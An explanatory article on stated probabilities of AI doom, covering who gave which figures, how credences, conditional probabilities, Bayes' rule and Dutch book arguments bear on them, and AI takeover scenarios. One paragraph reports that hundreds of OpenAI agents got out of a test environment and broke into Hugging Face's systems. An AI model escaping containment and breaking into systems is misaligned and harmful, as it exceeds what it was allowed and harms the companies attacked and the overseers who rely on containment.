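# Stated probabilities of AI doom: what they mean and why they are hard to interpret

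## What is p(doom), and who has stated one?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably severe, permanent catastrophe. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. Researchers, company heads and commentators have given figures from zero to above 99% in interviews, posts and surveys. The exact event and deadline vary by speaker. None of the figures is based on the frequency of past cases, because no such catastrophe has happened.

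### The 10% of September 2026

The best-known figure, 10%, dates from one week in September 2026. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large amount of text. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

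Coxon's thread contained no percentage, but a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, did (alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims match what people intend). Within about a day, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right and that he and his colleagues did believe AI could kill all humans. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted the estimate that made the headlines: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at practically every mental task. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that the figure was his own and not the company's. Hubinger and Coxon were both talking about systems that do not exist yet. Hubinger rated the risk from today's models as low, and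 Coxon said on CNN, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, "Right now there's no risk of extinction."

On 9 September the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's figure. Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he said, "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," then added, "But nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." He also thought it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, it is unclear why 10% is reasonable and 1% is foolish.

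Much of the argument that followed was about motives. The Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт's *Шефът на Nvidia с прогноза за 2030* reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told CBS News the chance of the world ending by 2030 was 0%. He said the people predicting it must have some hidden reason, perhaps politics or a wish for attention. Hinton answered that Huang wants to sell more chips. NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* reports that the investor Michael Burry suspected the AI companies of hiding a slowdown or of talking up their valuations before going public. Coxon had at least removed the most obvious financial motive by leaving Anthropic after four months, before any of his equity vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Motives may explain why a person speaks up, but they are poor evidence on whether 10% is too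 high or too low.

Other critics challenged the substance of the claims. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that a scientific claim has to be one that people can prove or disprove. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, doubted that an AI system could get a lethal virus made and spread, because every step has to succeed in the right order. This is a good objection to that route, but it lowers the total probability only by that route's share, and Hinton speaks of "countless other ways" without giving a probability for any of them. At the opposite extreme, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of extinction by AI, called everyone's death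 "the most likely outcome".

### From a forum comment to the headlines

The term is much older than the episode. Its earliest known use is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left in May 2009 on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning well, many of whom worried early about advanced AI. The Canadian newspaper L'Express, drawing on a 2023 *New York Times* article, likewise traces it to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, with popularizing it. For more than a decade, the forum's readers and some AI researchers used it as shorthand, and partly as a dark joke.

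That changed after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Over the following months, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the Turing Award for deep learning, began to warn the public, and reporters started asking people in the industry for their p(doom). Surveys of AI researchers asked for similar probabilities. By 2024 a rock band had named its record label p(doom). Still, most people had no reason to know the word until Hubinger's post, and on 23 September 2026 the economics columnist Tim Harford described it in the *Financial Times* as "suddenly mainstream".

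### The numbers and the words that came with them

Figures like these change when people repeat them. L'Express attributed the 10% to Coxon. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, quoted Hubinger's deadline correctly in the article, but the summary above it shortened the deadline to "this decade", which is roughly six years earlier. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that Hinton asserted a 10% chance, when he had called someone else's estimate not unreasonable. The table therefore gives each number with the speaker's wording, or a close paraphrase where the original words were not available in English.

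| Speaker | Date | Probability | Event and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | September 2026 | 0% | The end of the world, by 2030 (paraphrase) |
| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | April 2024 | under 0.01% | "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | over 10% | "AI could kill all humans"; "within the next decade" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction, within three decades (paraphrase) |
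| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | around 20% | "that it turns out catastrophic" |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% | "things go really, really badly" |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | April 2023 | about 50% | Humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | 2025 | none in the title of his book | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |

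The highest and lowest figures need the most care. Published lists give Yudkowsky more than 95%, but the claim he published with Soares is conditional and has no percentage. They wrote that if somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone dies. International Business Times wrote in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that he "rejects a polite percentage". LeCun's 0.01% also comes from such lists, and the asteroid comparison conveys his meaning better than the exact figure. He has also said that AI could save humanity from extinction, as Magyar Nemzet reported in *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024).

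Hinton has given several estimates. In June 2024, at a question session held by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, he gave more than 50% as his own impression and 10–20% as his overall view after allowing for people who disagree with him. That December, Magyar Nemzet noted, he gave 10–20% over three decades, having earlier said 10%. In September 2026 he accepted 10% for a single decade. If the risk were 10% in every decade, humanity's chance of surviving three decades would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of extinction, higher than his earlier 10–20%. However, the risk need not be constant, and Hinton has not said that it is. By November he was expressing the 10–20% estimate as an 80–90% chance of survival, in an interview that Heute covered in *Nobelpreisträger schockt*.

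Some people who have thought about the question decline to give a figure. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote that he does not really know how worried he ought to be. He mentioned in passing that putting the chance of extinction within five years at 30% is not an extreme position in some circles.

### Two readings of "10%"

An insurer who puts the chance of a claim at 10% has usually counted past claims and found, for example, that about 100 of 1,000 similar policies led to one last year. The 10% is a frequency, the share of cases of a given kind in which an event occurs, and the insurer can check next year whether it still holds.

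A historian may also say there is a 10% chance that a certain letter is a forgery. There is only one letter, and it either is a forgery or isn't, so her 10% expresses how strongly she believes the claim, given what she knows about the ink, the handwriting and the seller. Philosophers call this a subjective probability, or credence. Someone who knows more about the seller can have a different credence without either of them having made a mistake.

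People who state a p(doom) mean a personal degree of belief, not a frequency. Hubinger wrote "I personally think". Hinton told NDTV that his 10–20% is more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. A frequency can't be measured because nobody can "rerun the game" if AI takes over, as Hinton said in an interview that Common Dreams quoted in *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*.

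In the same interview, Hinton compared the risk to boarding a bus, which nobody would do if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison is slightly misleading, because buses run every day and a transport authority can count crashes. But the reasoning behind the decision also applies to AI. A 10% chance of dying is a reason to stay off the bus wherever the 10% came from, and Hinton says as much: "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk." Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) includes his next remark, that we do not know how serious. On that account, his 10% is more a warning about the rough size of the risk than a measurement of it.

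Part of the disagreement with Huang is about whether a stated probability is a frequency or a degree of belief. Geo News reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) that Huang said on Ezra Klein's podcast, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." That would be a fair complaint if Hinton had claimed to report a frequency. But Huang's 0% isn't based on a count either, and as a degree of belief it is more confident than Hinton's.

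### Conditions, priors and Bayes' rule

Much of the apparent disagreement about p(doom) comes from people attaching different conditions to their numbers. A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the probability of A assuming B is true. In October 2026, Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave a 50% probability of doom if somebody creates artificial superintelligence. Someone who agrees with him about that risk, but sees only a 20% chance that anyone will create superintelligence, would have an unconditional p(doom) of 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, leaving aside catastrophes from weaker AI.

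Bengio's 2023 estimate of 20% also combined several probabilities. He started from a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade and a better than 50% chance that, if it did, AI itself or people using it would turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so he must have included at least one other factor that lowered the result to around 20%, such as a chance that humanity fends off the attack.

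Credences also change as news comes in. The probability a person holds before taking a piece of evidence into account is the prior, and Bayes' rule gives the probability that person should hold afterwards:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1%, and a piece of evidence is ten times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false, say 50% against 5%. In 10,000 such situations, the claim is true in 100, and the evidence turns up in 50 of those. The claim is false in the other 9,900, and the evidence turns up in 495 of those. The evidence therefore turns up 545 times, and the claim is true in 50 of those cases, or about 9%. Strong evidence has made the claim about nine times as probable, but it is still probably false. For a given prior, only the ten-to-one ratio matters, so the answer would be the same with 5% against 0.5%.

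In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Infobae describes a technology world split between people who saw the attack as a sign of worse to come and people who thought the alarmed were attributing human traits to software that follows instructions. In terms of Bayes' rule, the first group thinks such an event is much more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one, while the second thinks it is about equally likely in both. If one person from each group started at 1%, the attack could raise the first person's estimate to 9% and leave the second's at 1%.

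The prior matters just as much as the evidence. The same ten-to-one evidence raises a prior of 10% to about 53%, but no evidence can change a prior of exactly zero, because the rule multiplies by the prior. Taken literally, Huang's 0% would commit him to ignoring all future evidence on the question, so it is more charitable to read it as meaning that the risk by 2030 is too small to bother with.

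A stated p(doom) is hard to interpret for several reasons. Often it is unclear which event the number is about: Hubinger's "kill all humans" and Amodei's "really, really badly" could describe entirely different outcomes. The number expresses a degree of belief, which people are not used to seeing as a percentage, and it is fair to ask whether an event so unlike anything before it has a probability at all. There is little evidence to move anyone far from their prior. Nor can anyone score these forecasts in the ordinary way. Harford recalls that the standard remedy for vague predictions is to set a deadline and wait, but notes that this is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of everyone. If people are still here in 2036, that will fit a forecast of 10% almost as well as a forecast of 1%. Audiences may also misunderstand a speaker who has been careful about all of this.

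## Which event is the probability about?

People mean different things by doom, so two people who both give a p(doom) of 10% may disagree about almost everything to do with AI, and two who give 10% and 50% may hold the same views. Isaac King, who thinks people worried about AI should drop the term, listed some of its meanings in *Stop talking about p(doom)*. It can mean the probability that AI kills us within 5–10 years, that it does so within 80–200 years, or that we die shortly after someone builds either AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence. King estimated that there were about ten more. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses it for the chance that AI kills us at any point in the future, and some people use it for other dangers, such as nuclear war.

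Each meaning leads to a different argument. Someone who doubts that AI will kill us within ten years may just doubt that today's language models can become AGI, while someone who doubts that we would die soon after superintelligence must think that somebody will manage to align it or that it would be harmless anyway. If they don't say which question they are answering, they will end up arguing about different claims.

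### What counts as doom

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called doom a "catch-all" for several paths to catastrophe, from people using AI as a weapon to AI systems escaping human control. The outcomes also vary. AI might kill everyone, or only most people. AI systems might take over permanently but treat the people living under them quite well. People might also use AI to set up a permanent dictatorship, which wouldn't require the AI to rebel. Someone who expects AI to kill all but a few thousand people could truthfully put the chance of extinction near zero.

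Collections of experts' estimates often mix these events. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, includes three estimates that can't be meaningfully averaged because they cover different outcomes or time periods. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind gave about 20% when an interviewer asked for the probability that she herself would die from AI before 2100. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for the year after something like human-level AI. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave 50% for AI wiping us out over an "undefined time period".

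Even a carefully argued estimate can leave the event vague. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" causes an existential catastrophe (the permanent loss of humanity's potential, by extinction or otherwise) at about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* objects that Ord doesn't say precisely what he means by unaligned. On one definition, an AI is unaligned only if it isn't trying to follow its operator's instructions or values, so the 1 in 10 wouldn't include a catastrophe in which an AI faithfully helped a tyrant to enslave everyone.

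### One researcher, several numbers

Paul Christiano's estimates from 2023 show how much the definition matters. That April, Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, discussed the risk on the podcast *Bankless*. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reported that he thought there was a 50% chance of doom. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* quoted him in the same interview as giving a "10-20 percent chance of AI takeover" with many or most humans dead. He soon published a longer list of estimates because people had misunderstood the ones on the podcast.

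| Event | Christiano's estimate, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Takeover by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| Takeover later on, by AI systems that other AI systems build | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die in that period because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die in that period for another reason, such as war or terrorism | 9% |
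| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "most humans" to mean more than half. In a takeover, AI systems that don't share our values govern the world, though he thought many people might well survive. The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia or "driving ourselves crazy". The 22% already includes the 11% for mass death after a takeover.

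Christiano's p(doom) in 2023 was therefore 46%, 22% or 20%, depending on the definition, and lower if doom requires everybody to die. TechRadar and Al-Sibai were both roughly right. Christiano also warned that his numbers had "0.5 significant figures", and that he might say 50% one day and 66% or 33% the next. His estimates can thus vary as much from day to day as they do between definitions. His mood can raise or lower all of them together, but a ruined future must always be at least as probable as a takeover, because he counts every takeover as a ruined future.

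When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, Christiano warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, 2026). Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. The 15% matches his 2023 estimate for takeover by AI systems that humans build, but that estimate had no deadline, while the new one covers only the period to 2029. If he means roughly the same thing by loss of control as he did by takeover, he has become more worried, since he presumably sees some risk after 2029 as well.

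### Ten percent by when?

Hubinger's figure was over 10% within a decade and Ord's was about 10% within a century. The two sound alike, but they imply very different levels of danger. Suppose the risk is 10% in every decade, for as long as humanity has survived the decades before. There are 7.4 decades between 2026 and 2100, so the chance of getting through all of them is

0.9^7.4 ≈ 0.46

and the chance of doom by 2100 is about 54%. In the other direction, a 10% risk by 2100 at a constant rate comes to only about 1.4% per decade. Anyone who hears "10% this century" and repeats it as "10% in ten years" has made the near future look about seven times as dangerous.

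The yearly risk probably isn't constant. Christiano's 2026 estimates are 4 percentage points for the first year and another 11 for the following two, so he expects the yearly risk to grow. Some people expect a single dangerous period just after the first AGI, when one system could gain a decisive advantage. A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* pointed out that, in that case, the probability of doom within a few years of AGI is close to the probability of doom at any time, so the exact deadline matters much less.

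The probability of doom by a given year depends partly on whether AGI arrives before then. A person who thinks AGI is decades away but will be very hard to align can consistently have a low p(doom) for 2030 and a high one for 2100. Christiano's 2023 estimates instead covered the ten years after powerful AI arrives. This separates the danger of the technology from the date of its invention, but a listener who wants to know the probability of doom by 2040 also has to estimate when powerful AI will arrive.

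### Given superintelligence, or outright?

Multiplying a conditional probability by the chance of its condition, as in the example with Irving's 50%, can hide a disagreement. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone builds superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance that humanity would not survive it. Ben puts these chances at 80% and 12.5%. Leaving aside catastrophes from weaker AI, Anna's p(doom) is 20% × 50% and Ben's is 80% × 12.5%, so both are 10%.

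On a panel, Anna and Ben would appear to agree, because both put p(doom) at 10%. If a company then announced that it had built a superintelligence, and they both believed it, Anna's p(doom) would jump to 50% while Ben's would rise to 12.5%. Anna had all along thought superintelligence was more dangerous than Ben did but less likely to be built, and the two disagreements happened to cancel out.

Asking for the two factors separately solves this problem but creates a smaller one. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* recommends distinguishing the probability of doom "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from the probability all things considered. One reader objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, since the techniques will have changed by then, so the conditional figure could greatly overstate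 the risk. People would also quote it as a forecast of what is going to happen. (Some estimates multiply many more than two steps, which brings difficulties of its own.)

### Before or after listening to other people

In June 2024, Hinton gave a figure of more than 50% before allowing for the views of people who disagree with him, and 10–20% after allowing for them. King draws the same distinction between a person's inside view and their ultimate probability.

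A listener who wants to combine several experts' opinions needs to know whether each expert has given their own impression or a probability adjusted for other people's opinions. Suppose three researchers study the question separately and form impressions of 60%, 15% and 15%, which average 30%. If the worried researcher then talks to the two sceptics and reports 30% instead of 60%, the average falls to 20%. The listener has counted the sceptics' opinions twice, once in their own reports and again in the worried researcher's. Hinton's 50% would therefore be the right number to include in an average, although 10–20% is the better guide to what he believes after considering other people's opinions.

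### Forecasts that depend on what people do

Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that has a 10% chance of hitting the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. If somebody is sure to launch a deflection mission, and the mission would work nine times out of ten, the overall probability of an impact is only 1%. Both figures are correct, but it would be a mistake to cancel the mission because the risk is only 1%, since the risk would then go back up to 10%. Someone deciding whether to pay for the mission needs both figures.

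AI has no such natural starting point. An asteroid keeps coming if people do nothing, but AI exists only if people build it. Climate change also results from human activity, but we can at least describe a world in which people burn fuel as usual and make no special effort to cut emissions. It is harder to describe AI development as usual with no special effort on safety, because some safety work is ordinary product development. Customers won't pay for a system that ignores their instructions, for example. This commercial pressure doesn't remove the problem, though. It gives companies a reason to fix the faults that customers notice, and customers may not notice if a system will behave well only until it has the power to do otherwise.

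Christiano ran into this difficulty when a reader asked what his estimates assumed. They assumed that people would do their best to prevent a takeover. With no such effort, he said, his 15% for takeover by AI systems that humans build would become something like 50%, and if the neglect continued indefinitely, the chance of an eventual takeover might be 80–90%. He added that much depends on what "no effort" means and that the idea may not be fully coherent. Ord's estimates also assume that humanity takes serious steps to reduce the risk. On that assumption, he puts the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes this century at one in six, and under business as usual at about twice that. A speaker therefore has to choose a baseline and describe it, for example by assuming that governments pass no new laws on AI and companies go on spending what they do now on safety. Such a baseline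 is less clear-cut than the one in the asteroid case, but it is good enough to compare one policy with another.

A single p(doom) also doesn't show whether someone thinks people can't prevent a catastrophe or thinks they won't. Suppose one pessimist puts the risk at 80% whatever anyone does. Another puts it at 95% if governments fail to act and 20% if they act, but sees only a 20% chance that they will. The second pessimist's overall risk is also 80% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20%), but only the second has reason to urge governments to act. In a footnote, the *If Anyone Builds It* site calls a single probability "defeatist" and would prefer several, each assuming a different response from society. It warns that if most pessimists think people won't act, and everyone else takes them to mean that people can't, the forecast could bring about an entirely preventable disaster.

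Stating a probability can therefore change it. Suppose the risk would be 30% if nobody talked about it, and every ten points of stated risk frighten people into precautions that remove five points of actual risk. A forecaster who announces 30% lowers the risk to 15%, which makes the forecast too high. The only accurate forecast is 20%, because it removes ten points and leaves 20%. A forecast can also turn out too low if the forecaster gives a low number because they expect everyone to be careful, and the audience concludes from it that there is no need to be.

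Hubinger's estimate may have changed the likelihood of the outcome it describes, which one person's opinion at a party would not do. Coxon's original post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence, was soon organizing a briefing for other senators on the dangers of AI. If a ban passes and nobody dies, Hubinger's estimate may still have been reasonable when he made it.

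Some people conclude that putting a probability on doom is a mistake. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, says he grew frustrated after routinely hearing people at AI companies talk about the probability of doom fatalistically, as though their own choices didn't affect it. He considers the phrase good for marketing and bad for understanding. The usual reply is that people ask sensible questions all the time about outcomes that depend on what they do, such as "Are we winning the war?" or "Will the new virus overwhelm the hospitals?"

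The reply is right about most people. Nearly everyone who hears a p(doom) can do nothing alone that would noticeably change it. They are like a civilian deciding whether to leave a city during a war, who wants the overall odds because the outcome is more or less out of her hands. The executives Nielsen complained about are like a general choosing between two plans. He needs to know the odds under each plan, and an overall figure that already includes a guess about his own decision is of little use to him.

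### Yudkowsky's objections, and a partial defence

Although L'Express credited Yudkowsky with popularizing the term, he wishes people would stop using it. He says he spent two decades telling people not to trade at parties their made-up dates for AGI's arrival, and they then started trading p(doom) instead. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his reasons. He wants probabilities that are conditional on particular actions, and he notes that people with the same number may have "wildly different models", as Anna and Ben do. He also thinks that putting a number on a vague intuition may distort it, and that most people lack the training to express such a number meaningfully. He complains, too, that people use the figure to identify themselves, like "some sort of weird astrological sign".

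Instead of p(doom), Yudkowsky would ask people for the minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. The answer would show what a person thinks should happen, but several readers found the question no clearer. They asked whose policy he meant, since it could be an international treaty, American regulation or an agreement among the leading laboratories. They also asked how sure one has to be that a policy would prevent extinction. If a policy that leaves a 1% risk is good enough and one that leaves 10% isn't, the question still depends on a probability. Another reader compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France within fifty years. Yudkowsky's first two objections are strong against a single number with no explanation, but not against numbers in general. One of his critics in the thread, who called "P(AI takeover)"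 a reasonable thing to ask about, mostly uses probabilities conditional on a particular strategy for reducing the risk.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* makes a more modest case for the term. Its author, whose own figure is about 80%, asks people at AI companies for their p(doom) to decide what to discuss with them. If the answer is below 1%, they should discuss whether there is a danger. If it is 80%, they already agree that there is, and can discuss what someone in that job should do. The number only starts the conversation, and the useful part comes from asking "why?" The author concedes that people mean different things by the term and doesn't think it is worth spreading.

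This works when the answers are very far apart. In a debate on the podcast *Doom Debates*, the physicist Max Tegmark gave more than 90% and the policy analyst Dean Ball gave less than 0.1%. Different definitions are unlikely to explain a gap that wide, and knowing about it helps a listener understand why they want different policies. In the middle of the range, the number is much less reliable. Comparing numbers alone would have hidden the disagreement between Anna and Ben, and it made Christiano seem to disagree with himself. The follow-up question is therefore essential, starting with what the speaker means by doom.

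### What a complete statement would contain

Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes Hubinger's post, which was better than most by these standards because it named both an outcome and a deadline. He didn't say how likely he thinks superintelligence is within that decade, or what he assumes governments and companies will do in the meantime. "I personally think" suggests that he was giving his own impression, but it could equally be his view after weighing everyone else's.

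A forecaster could fill these gaps in a few sentences. She might put 10% on AI killing more than half of humanity by the end of 2036, and explain that this is her final view after accounting for people who disagree. She might add that nearly all of the risk comes from superintelligence, which she thinks has a 50% chance of arriving by then, so her estimate given superintelligence is about 20%. Finally, she might give a 60% chance to companies and governments carrying on much as they are, in which case the risk is 15%, and a 40% chance to strict international limits, in which case it is 2.5%. The overall figure is still 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 2.5%, or 10%, but her listeners now also know that she expects strict limits to cut the risk by five-sixths.

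## What does it mean to hold a probability of ten percent?

Even when a forecaster specifies the outcome, the deadline and all her assumptions, it may still be unclear what her 10% means. She doesn't expect AI to destroy humanity but doesn't rule it out, and it isn't obvious why 10% describes her state of mind better than 5% or 20%. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently developed similar ways to measure a belief by the bets a person would accept.

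De Finetti and Ramsey both thought of probability as something people already use when they act. De Finetti's *On the Probability Concept* (1933) begins with the observation that everyone relies on the probability of their conjectures to reason and to manage their affairs, and its first example is a budget. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), Ramsey measured a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it.

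### Prices and urns

Suppose a historian is unsure whether a letter is forged, and a laboratory is about to settle the matter. Someone offers her a ticket that pays $100 if the letter is forged. If she would buy the ticket at any price below $10 and sell it at any price above $10, her credence, the probability she assigns to forgery, is 10%. The philosopher Alan Hájek gives the general definition in *Dutch Book Arguments*. A person has credence p in a claim if she values a bet that pays S when the claim is true, and nothing otherwise, at p × S. She must be willing to take either side at her price, because someone who only had to buy could name too low a price, and someone who only had to sell could name too high a price.

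Money makes this measure less exact than it looks. Someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home may accept terrible odds to get it, and Ramsey noted that people are reluctant to bother with trifles. Comparing the bet with a draw from an urn avoids most of this problem. Suppose the historian can choose between winning $1,000 if the letter is a forgery and winning $1,000 if a ball drawn blind from an urn of 100 is red. If she would bet on the letter when 9 of the balls are red and on the urn when 11 are, her credence is about 10%. The prize is the same either way, so it doesn't matter how much she needs the money.

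The American statistician Leonard Savage built a theory on choices like this one in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that if a person's choices between uncertain options meet certain consistency conditions, she chooses as if she gave every event a definite probability and every outcome a value, then picked the option with the highest average value. She need not have any numbers in mind. One of the conditions is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.

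### A sure loss

A person's credences also have to fit together. If her probabilities for rain and no rain tomorrow don't add up to 100%, a bookmaker can offer her bets that each seem fair to her but together guarantee a loss. For example, if she gives 60% to each, she would pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains and $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so if she buys both, she spends $120 and gets back $100. If she gives 40% to each, she would sell the bookmaker both tickets for $80 and then have to pay out $100.

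A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, called a person's degrees of belief coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. A coherent person never gives a probability below zero, gives 100% to anything logically certain, and gives "A or B" the sum of the probabilities of A and B when the two can't both happen. In 1955 John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman separately proved the converse, that nobody can make a Dutch book against someone who follows these rules. Without that result, the argument for following the rules would be weak, since people who followed them might be as exposed to a guaranteed loss as people who didn't.

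The same rules apply to forecasts of doom, if we pretend that somebody could settle the bets. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to extinction by 2036 and 8% to extinction by 2100. A bookmaker sells her a $100 ticket on the earlier date for $10 and buys a $100 ticket on the later date from her for $8, which leaves her $2 down. If extinction comes by 2036, the two tickets cancel out. If it comes after 2036 but by 2100, she owes another $100. If it doesn't come by 2100, neither ticket pays, so she loses at least $2 in every case.

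Conditional probabilities have to fit in as well. Anna put 20% on superintelligence this century and 50% on doom if somebody builds it. De Finetti's way to give the 50% a price is a bet with a refund. She pays $50 and receives $100 if somebody builds superintelligence and doom follows, but she gets her $50 back if nobody builds it. Now suppose she carelessly put 15%, instead of 10%, on superintelligence followed by doom. A bookmaker could sell her a $100 ticket on that combination for $15, buy the refundable bet from her for $50, and buy from her, for $10, a ticket that pays $50 if anyone builds superintelligence. Anna starts $45 ahead, but it doesn't last:

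| What happens | Anna receives | Anna pays | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligence | $0 | $50 | –$5 |
| Somebody builds it and humanity survives | $0 | $50 | –$5 |
| Somebody builds it and doom follows | $100 | $150 | –$5 |

She can avoid the loss by multiplying correctly and lowering the 15% to 10%, or by changing one of the other two figures to match.

A person can coherently give 1% to doom and 99% to survival, or 90% to doom and 10% to survival. Either estimate could be wildly wrong about AI, but no bookmaker could use it to guarantee her a loss. Even 0% is coherent, although Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against p(doom), calls it a logical impossibility. Someone with a credence of zero would give away a ticket that pays out if doom happens, a deal on which she can lose but never win. Some philosophers consider this a fault and would forbid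 certainty about anything that logic leaves open. But as Hájek points out, she can consistently answer that the losing case doesn't trouble her, because she is certain it won't happen.

### Why not just refuse to bet?

Most people never meet a bookmaker who wants to exploit their incoherence, and anyone who sees a sure loss coming can refuse the bets. Hájek compares the threat to the risk of a painful death in Venice, which only people who go there face, but which gives them little reason to stay away.

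An incoherent person can also be guaranteed a win. If the bookmaker buys the two rain tickets from her at $60 each, she collects $120, pays out $100 whether or not it rains, and keeps $20. Hájek named this a Czech book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits Hájek himself with the reply, which is to assume that people accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. A coherent person who gives rain a 50% chance would then also sell both tickets at $60 each, since she expects to gain from each sale. Coherent people can therefore get sure wins too, while avoiding the sure losses that incoherent people are exposed to.

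A harder problem is the assumption that a set of bets is worth the sum of what each bet is worth separately, which *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) lists among the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either of two bets for the chance of a newspaper to read on the way, but he wouldn't make both and risk having to walk. One bet can also interfere with another. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines someone who has bet a large sum that she will buy no more bets today, and who will now refuse any bet, however confident she is of winning it.

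Losing money because of a belief also does not necessarily mean the belief is a bad one. The philosopher David Christensen, whom Hájek cites, pointed out that if a Bayesian Thought Police tortured everyone who broke the rules of probability, people would have an excellent reason to follow those rules, but their earlier beliefs would be no worse than before.

Ramsey had a reply to most of this, because he never thought that the money was the point. If a person's beliefs broke the laws of probability, he wrote, "his choice would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". Together, the two rain tickets guarantee $100. The person who gives 60% to each outcome would pay $100 for that guarantee as a single ticket, but $120 for it as two. Giving the same thing two prices is a mistake even if she never bets.

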